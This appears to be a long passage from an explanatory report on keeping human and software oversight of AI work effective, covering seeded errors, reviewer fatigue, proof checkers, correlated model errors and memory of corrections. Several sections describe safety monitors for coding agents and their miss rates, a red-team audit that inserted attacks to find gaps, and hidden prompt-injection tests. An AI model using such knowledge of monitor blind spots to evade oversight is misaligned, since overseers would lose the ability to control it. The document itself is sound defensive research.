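| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct answer | Average pay per task with no effort | Average pay per task with effort 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

Checking earns the reviewer 0.25 per task in every row. The rest of the money rewards the reviewer for answers that the AI would have got right anyway. An employer could avoid this by fining reviewers heavily for each error they let through, but pay can't be negative in the model, which is realistic for most jobs.

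More complicated payment rules don't solve the problem if they depend only on whether the final answers are right. Yin and colleagues prove that, when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the cost of a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other rules, such as a large bonus for a perfect month, may slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Spot checks don't help either, because the AI almost certainly got a randomly chosen task right.

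Their solution is to add seeded errors, which are mistakes placed in the work on purpose. Suppose the employer makes the AI's answer wrong on 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 whenever the reviewer corrects one of these. An extra unit of effort now earns 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5, whatever the AI's own error rate. The reviewer catches half of the seeded errors, so the bonuses cost 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task on average, compared with almost 500 under the old scheme at an error rate of 0.1%.

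An employer could get the same effort by paying a bounty of 500 for each real error a reviewer catches. At an error rate of 0.1%, this would also cost 0.25 per task on average. But a reviewer would earn the bounty only about once in 2,000 tasks, and many people would give up long before that. With seeding, reviewers earn smaller prizes more often, and the employer already knows the right answers.

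The model leaves out false alarms. Its reviewers earn the bonus only by supplying the right answer, but someone who only approves or rejects could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The employer would then have to charge reviewers for false alarms or limit them. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, while many people check carefully because they take pride in their work. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only with simulated reviewers who behave as the model assumes.

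Experiments with people partly support paying reviewers to find rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a higher reward for rare targets made people better at detecting them, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. In the study of emissions figures described earlier, a small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference.

Badly designed bonuses can do harm. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept an AI's label or choose one themselves. One group was paid 6 pence for every correct label. The other two were paid 3 pence, plus a bonus if they had chosen the correct label themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every image, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where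 the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | AI labels accepted | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but accuracy hardly changed. With a bonus on every image, the rate at which people chose to label an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer rose from 17% to 45%. Some of them had no doubt reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus was more useful, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people generally outperform the AI, though participants got through fewer images. Paying people to disagree with a machine, or to appear to think independently, is therefore much less useful than paying them to find errors.

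### Whether a worse system keeps people awake

If people stop checking a reliable system, an employer might do better with a less reliable one. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans made this argument in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, a firm chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision, and the person has to make an effort to learn which option is best. A person who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort. A firm that needs the effort may therefore let the person decide and invest less in making the AI reliable.

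Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked against the test results. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew which accuracy to expect and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

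Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system and were less likely to follow its recommendation. They were also more accurate on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When Dell'Acqua counted only whether each decision was right, the difference was not statistically significant. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse system.

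Dell'Acqua's experiment supports the claim that people make less effort with a better system much more strongly than the claim that a worse system leads to better decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the share of correct decisions from the experiment's regression results.

| Recommendations | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
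| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The firm would have done best by using the 85% system without the recruiters. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The result on the confidence scale was only just significant, and the two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that the AI had performed "very well", and the other that it had performed "well". Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

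Deliberately making a system worse would therefore be a poor way to keep reviewers attentive, since it adds real errors to the ones they already miss. Knowledge at Wharton draws a more useful lesson from Bastani and Cachon's work, which is to prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. A reviewer who knows that an agent struggles with foreign-currency invoices has reason to read those closely. Seeded errors can provide the same motivation without letting more real errors through.

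### Seeded errors in practice

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that screeners who spot the picture learn at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether it also helps people find real targets.

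In their first experiment, 102 students searched screens of L shapes for a T, which appeared on 10% of screens. In one part, the team added 50 screens. Either all of them contained a T or half of them did. After each added screen, the students learned where the T was, if there was one. They then found more of the Ts on the other screens. They raised hardly any false alarms and spent about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 on screens without a T.

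In later experiments, students looked for two targets, a T and an O, and seeding helped most with whichever one the team seeded more often. The benefit seemed to come from making a target appear more common, not from feedback by itself. If a company seeds only wrong amounts, its reviewers may become good at finding those and still miss payments to the wrong supplier. Seeded errors should cover every serious kind of error, including kinds that have not happened yet.

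Seeding can make errors many times more common in the outputs reviewers check. If 0.5% of a system's outputs are wrong and the company seeds errors in another 5%, more than one output in 20 will contain an error, instead of one in 200.

Other research is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding known cases among the images did not improve detection more than having two people read each image. If a company can afford a second reviewer for everything, seeding may add little.

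Searching for a letter is also much simpler than reviewing a contract. These experiments make it plausible that seeding would improve the review of AI output, but they can't show by how much. Seeding is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve attention, because it measures the catch rate.

Seeded errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them:

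- Someone can change a correct output, for example by altering a figure or a label. It is easy to make many errors this way, but they may not look like the system's own.
- The company can reuse mistakes that the system really made and someone later corrected. These look natural, but there may be too few of them, especially for a new system.

They recommend mixing the two. Another drawback of reusing old mistakes is that the company knows only about the ones someone caught. If reviewers have never noticed a certain kind of error, it won't appear among the seeds, and their measured catch rate will be too high. Errors found in a careful audit of random outputs, or through later complaints, help supply the missing kinds.

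The company also has to make sure that seeded errors never take effect. Anthropic did this in its study by changing only what the tester saw. An accounts department could keep a list of its seeds and block those payments automatically, whatever the reviewer decides. The company should tell reviewers that it seeds errors, but not where. In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers work harder only because they know about the seeds and the bonus. People who discover secret tests are also likely to resent them.

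### Fewer and weightier requests

People who get too many approval requests often turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

A deployer can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding in advance which actions are harmless. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without further checks, because version control records the edits for later review. A sandbox, which isolates the agent, makes more actions safe, but it takes work to set up and the agent often needs network access.

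Removing harmless requests also makes dangerous ones less rare among those that remain. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If rules allow 950 of the harmless ones automatically, the reviewer sees only 50 requests, and the share that is dangerous rises from 0.1% to 2%. The reviewer also has 20 times as long for each request, such as 100 seconds instead of five. This works only if the rules never let the dangerous action through, so they should be narrow and depend on things that software can check exactly, such as which folder a file is in.

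The requests that remain should describe a decision the reviewer can understand. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a meaningful piece of work before showing all its changes together. This makes it easier to see how the changes fit, but it is unsuitable for anything irreversible, and a very large batch encourages skimming. They also suggest offering several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both simple confirmation and what Amazon calls return of control, which lets a person change an action's details or add information before it goes ahead.

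Claude Code's users often reject its plans, so plans are a natural place to ask for approval. However, some developers in Felder and colleagues' interviews approved plans they didn't fully understand, and an agent may do something its plan didn't mention. Approving a plan therefore doesn't replace reviewing an irreversible step just before the agent takes it.

### Rotation and individual catch rates

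Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and moving reviewers between different kinds of work. The support for this comes mostly from older vigilance research such as Mackworth's. The fall in Anthropic's study suggests counting approvals as well as hours, since a reviewer can get through 50 prompts in a few minutes. Deployers can use seeded errors to set session length. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors in the first half hour and 45% in the second, they should change tasks after half an hour. If the catch rate is low from the start, more breaks probably won't help much.

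Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approval, and that employers should drop targets for the number of items reviewed. A developer who approves an agent's commands usually wants the agent to finish the job, and each rejection delays the developer's own work. Both recommendations are easier for a payments department to follow than for one person working with a coding agent.

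Seeded errors can be used to measure each reviewer's catch rate, but a precise estimate requires many of them. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeds has a measured catch rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. For 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%. If a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a month and 5% of them are seeds, it takes two months to collect 100. Differences between reviewers in a single month's results will therefore be mostly due to chance. Reviewers should also get seeds of about equal difficulty, and the record should include false alarms.

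Mitchell and colleagues propose other signs of failing attention. Reviews may become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work becomes more complicated. A reviewer may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These data are easy to collect but, like the rising approval rates in code review, they may only mean that the system has improved, so a missed seeded error is more direct evidence of inattention.

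Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to rank or dismiss people, and reviewers who fear this will try to look attentive, for instance by leaving a page open longer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed seed to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This is a sensible first response, because when most reviewers miss the same seeds, the display or the workload is a more likely cause than any one person.

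### Whether agent design wears oversight down

Mitchell and colleagues blame the products more than most researchers do. They argue that companies design agents for speed and task completion, then expect users to supply the oversight. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step, following a long plan and reading a record that grows faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because with practice users approve more quickly and understand less.

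Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often evaluate and train their systems on what users approve. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a system trained on those approvals may produce more such summaries, and users may then check even less. The separate steps are plausible, since people prefer systems that agree with them and agents have hidden failures in tests, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop only as a possibility. They recommend comparing approvals with independent measures of review quality before using them for training.

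Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired person won't read them. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that the law already requires oversight.

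Their case is strongest on attention within a single session. Anthropic's results fit it closely, and Anthropic was well placed to design better prompts. The reply about better tools also has some support, because the redesigned display in the Microsoft studies made reviewers faster and more confident without raising their catch rate. The evidence that using AI weakens people's abilities over time is more preliminary, and much of it comes from self-reports and studies of tasks other than oversight.

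Mitchell and colleagues give too little credit to the objection that people adapt. Claude Code's users approve nearly every command but reject many plans, which may be a reasonable way to use limited attention if they inspect the finished work. This approach fails when a command does irreversible damage before anyone sees the result. So the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that approving actions one by one wears down attention, while other forms of oversight may wear it down less.

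Research on other kinds of automation supports most of their remedies, but few have been tried on people supervising AI agents. Some would also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them think before accepting an answer, so a company that adds such steps may lose users to one that doesn't. They point out that breaks, rotation, seeded errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time. A deployer should probably start with these, because reviewers who have stopped paying attention are unlikely to notice that they have.

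## Using software to check software

Software can check every output for much less than a person would cost, and it doesn't lose concentration after 50 prompts, so it is an obvious way to help reviewers who miss rare errors. How much it helps depends on the kind of checker and whether it catches errors that other checks miss.

### Exact checks, classifiers and critics

An exact checker applies a fixed rule. It can be a test that runs a program and compares the result with the right answer, an accounting check that debits equal credits, or a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Unless it has a bug, an exact checker correctly reports whether its rule was met, but it checks nothing else. For example, the accounting check would miss a payment to the wrong supplier, because the debits and credits would still be equal.

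A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Banks, for example, use classifiers to score card payments for fraud. A classifier can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it misses some errors and raises some false alarms. The organization using it can measure how often each happens by testing it on labelled cases, though the results hold only while new cases resemble the ones tested.

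A language model can also act as a critic, which reads a piece of work and gives an opinion on it. Critics can judge work that has no exact test, such as a legal brief or a business plan, but they make the same sorts of mistakes as other language models. The line between critics and classifiers isn't sharp, since Claude Code's automatic check approves or blocks commands like a classifier but runs on a language model.

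Ding and colleagues rank sources of evidence for AI research agents, with formal proof at the top, followed by tests that run the code and by physical experiments. Human judgment and the opinions of models are in the bottom band. A deployer should therefore use exact checks wherever they apply, and save model critics and people for the rest.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) combined several checks in *Formalizing CPython*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each copied function had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Lean checked the proofs, and an agent that had not written the copy reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

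Exact checks are weakest where nobody has written the rule down. Logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

### Why a proof needs no track record

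A proof checker lets people rely on a proof without knowing how often its author makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. People still need to trust the checker, but it is a small program that experts can examine closely.

A critic that sometimes accepts wrong answers can't reliably stop an agent that keeps submitting new ones. If the critic accepts 1% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one in 100 wrong attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

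Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which became public in November 2026, is an extreme example of a proof that people trust without reading. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that it has 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers accepted it. People still have to read the statement of the hypothesis, which is only a few lines long, and the definitions it depends on, because a checker can't verify that a statement means what its author intended.

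According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how a translation error made a false step provable. Researchers asked a language model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation required *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim could be proved.

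Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models judging specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do, missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, so it benefits from this message, but the figures come from academic papers.

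People miss these faults too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit a benchmark for verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company Cryspen, found a similar fault in Cryspen's cryptographic library, where one specification had described a different calculation from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. A finished proof would have confirmed that the code matched the wrong specification. Someone other than its author should therefore read a specification, ideally after trying it on a few cases with known answers.

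The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation examined proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs depend on Lean itself, on the software that translated the design into Lean, on the authors' version of the official rules for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, and on certain lookup tables being right. An author can also declare a claim to be an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

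### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used proofs to check existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

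The statements to prove came from fuzz tests that programmers had already written. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and checks whether it crashes. An input it has not tried could still cause a crash, whereas a proof covers every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes. For any smaller input, each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

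OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. A reviewer needs to read only the 239 test programs and the model of the computer they run on, not the proofs themselves, which is still a lot of work but possible. The attempt to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat.

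The guarantee is narrower than "this library is secure". A library that returned the wrong data without crashing could still meet it. The guarantee also doesn't cover functions that the tests never call, and it depends on the RISC-V and Linux environment behaving as modelled.

For most office work, no one can write a complete specification. But a company can often write rules against the worst failures, such as a rule that money may go only to accounts on an approved list. Software can then check every payment against that list, whatever the agent's track record.

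### What a second checker adds

To learn how useful a checker is alongside another one, the deployer has to run both on the same errors and count how many each catches that the other misses, because a checker's own catch rate doesn't show this. Anthropic published these counts for the 1,053 dangerous commands described earlier.

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
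| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On its own, the software caught 937 of the commands, or 89.0%. Adding a check by people raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. People caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the software missed, or about 5% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%). That 5% is the rate to use when deciding whether their check is worth adding.

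Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each approval. If software already checks every action, having people approve each one too would stop one more dangerous action for about every 175,000 actions they review, which would take them about 240 hours. Adding the software to a process with only human approval would have stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people let through.

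These counts come from paid testers clicking through many prompts, so they are not evidence against careful review of a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that a person check Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. The counts also leave out false alarms. If an output has to pass two checkers, the second adds false alarms of its own.

A system can also do well in a test mostly for reasons other than its checker. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested three Claude models for Anthropic by running each of 72 scenarios ten times, with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. No attack succeeded with the automatic check on, but only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded with it off, or about two in 2,160 attempts. The test therefore shows that the models resist these attacks, but it provides little evidence of how much the check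 helps.

### Errors that two checkers share

Two checkers have correlated errors if they miss the same cases more often than chance would produce. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of errors, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the checkers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same errors.

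Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and two AI critics each miss 20% of them. If their misses are independent, 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2), or 40, get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), or 120 errors, three times what a deployer who assumed independence would expect. If the correlation is 1, the second critic catches no errors that the first missed.

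In Anthropic's study, the software missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, but would have caught about 16 if the misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, but with such different miss rates it could not have been higher than 0.14. The commands that the software missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

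Language models share many more errors than they would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

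In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' answers overlapped than their accuracy would predict. They accounted for accuracy because two models that are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. By this measure, models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

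Both papers are from 2025, so their exact figures may not apply to current models. But in the more recent test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of an easy question, which suggests that models still make some of the same errors.

Buying a critic from a different company gives less protection than it seems to. It probably helps more to give the critic evidence the first system did not use, such as the result of running the code or the original contract. Anthropic improved its automatic check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public.

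### Whether AI checking AI creates false confidence

Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because the systems share blind spots. In the worked example, a manager who sees two critics approve the same output may treat their agreement as strong confirmation, although both could be making the same mistake. If the manager then cuts human review, the company may be less safe than it was with one critic that nobody fully trusted.

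The main reply is that a deployer can audit a machine reviewer's record directly. Measuring one person's catch rate with seeded errors can take months, but a deployer can test software on thousands of known errors and correct outputs in a day, and repeat the test whenever the software changes. In Anthropic's study, the software's catch rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic has tried such an audit with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones got past the automatic check. Anthropic improved the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

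The results on unseen attacks show that Anthropic did more than fix the examples it was given. But Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. An audit also covers only the kinds of error the auditors think of.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is more open to the objection. The company compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A language model graded the harm, so it may have missed the same things as the check. Users also chose which mode to use, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

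The objection is therefore strongest when nobody can establish the right answer without asking another model. A deployer with independent ground truth can measure how many errors the critics share.

### Where machine review has matched people

The best evidence that software can take over part of a review comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

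Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. These results alone did not show how many cancers each procedure missed. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published those figures in *The Lancet*, counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

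| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which is within the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as the limit. So the trial shows that the new procedure was not much worse by this measure and saved a lot of work. It doesn't show that software can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist still read every image.

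Machine reviewers do much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model. The researchers scored them individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scorers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

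In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

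The test's only ground truth is the researchers' preferences, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. A low score could therefore mean that the models have different tastes, not worse judgment. A commenter on *TASTE* also estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web and did little reasoning before they answered. More time and better tools might improve both scores. Until someone shows that they do, a research organisation has little reason to expect one of these models to choose between such proposals better than a coin toss would.

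## Turning caught errors into improvement

When a clerk corrects a wrong invoice, the same error will recur on later invoices unless the correction also changes whatever produced it. Pointing out an error to the person who made it is a less reliable way to prevent a repeat than managers usually assume.

### When feedback helps people

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their work and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer ahead of about 66% of people without feedback. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse, and sampling error can't explain this.

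Kluger and DeNisi report in *Feedback Interventions* (1998) that positive and negative feedback had similar effects on average. They think the effect depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. People work on the gaps they notice between their results and their goals, and feedback about the person draws attention away from the task. Both praise and destructive criticism made feedback less effective. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need it probably benefit least.

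Feedback worked better when people had a clear goal. A clerk will probably learn more from "this went to an old account, so compare the number with the supplier file" than from "be more careful". Kluger and DeNisi also advise organisations to test whether their feedback works.

### Why aviation withholds punishment

An organisation can't learn from errors that nobody reports. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

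The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The system is run by the space agency NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The aviation regulator can't use a report against the person who sent it, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

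This leniency is practical, since the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it, and a penalty would encourage them to keep quiet. Like other incident reports, these show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

A clerk who approved an agent's wrong payment might fear punishment. The agent's log records what the agent did but not why the clerk believed it, so a deployer should let staff report mistaken approvals without penalty, except in cases of deliberate misconduct.

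### Where a correction goes

A correction to an automated system can take several routes, and some of them lead nowhere.

| Route | What it repairs | How long it lasts | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in a conversation | The current task | Until the session ends, at most | Little outside that task |
| Stored instruction or memory | Similar tasks, if the system follows it | Until someone changes it | Tasks it doesn't fit |
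| Test for every new version | Nothing directly, but it exposes a repeat of the error | As long as it matches the real work | Good versions, if the test is wrong |
| Changed training data | A broad class of cases | As long as developers keep using that model or data | Unrelated behaviour |
| Fixed limit | Nothing directly, but it blocks a kind of action | Until someone removes it | Legitimate work |

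Most users correct an agent by telling it what it did wrong. This usually doesn't change the underlying model, so the correction exists only in the text of the conversation. Unless the system saves the correction, the next session starts without it.

Saving a correction doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and tested whether six models followed them on 19 new tasks, using 29 checks.

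| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory store that retrieved related corrections | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plan, then broke it anyway. Checking whether they had followed the rules helped more than selecting the right rules to show them. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 39.2% of the preferences in one set of tasks with TellOnce, 81.5% with the next-best method and 100% without memory. Its task scores hardly changed. TellOnce is a clear improvement, but it still leaves too many violations for a rule that protects against serious harm.

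Stored corrections can also do damage. *Decision Context* (2026) warns that a rule can lose its qualifiers when the system generalises it, or conflict with a later correction. If the agent then applies the rule to the wrong case, it may do worse than with no memory. Suppose a clerk says "leave out the tax on this one" about an exempt supplier. An agent that saves this as "leave out the tax" will get most later invoices wrong. *MindMemOS* (2026) therefore keeps corrections that apply only to the current task out of its permanent memory.

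The right amount of memory for an agent depends on its model. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had agents at IBM write short lessons from their own past tasks, then merged similar lessons into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 test tasks without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 of them. With a 12-rule summary, it completed only 82.7%, because most of the benefit came from lessons that had come up just once. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but reached 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

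A test is most useful for faults that a later change could bring back. While turning their research into a product, Jayaram and colleagues found that one stage of their software was silently dropping information that a later stage needed. They fixed the fault and added a test that fails if it recurs.

Changing the training data can correct behaviour in situations that no written rule mentions, but it can also change behaviour that was already right. A company that uses another firm's model often can't retrain it, so it has to report the error to the developer and needs its own fix in the meantime.

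A deployer should remove an agent's ability to make the worst errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the live data and the backups were both within reach, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. Keeping the backups under a separate account that the agent can't use removes its access to them. The drawback is that someone else has to do any legitimate work on the backups.

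### Following one error to its cause

One guideline that IBM's agents wrote for themselves said that when a program returns a list a page at a time, the agent should keep asking for pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the program's default was 5, so when it received five items, it concluded that this was the last page and stopped. As a result, it failed a task that it had completed without the guideline. Many separate lessons had supported the guideline, which showed that the situation was common but not that the guideline was right.

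Suppose the same rule reaches an agent in an accounts department. The agent reports that the company owes a supplier €2,000, but the supplier's statement shows €4,800. A clerk finds that the agent counted five unpaid invoices of €400 each and missed seven others. This is what should happen next:

1. **Record the cause.** "Missed seven invoices" describes the symptom. The cause is a stored rule that depends on a page limit the agent doesn't know. To confirm this, someone changes only the rule and runs the task again.
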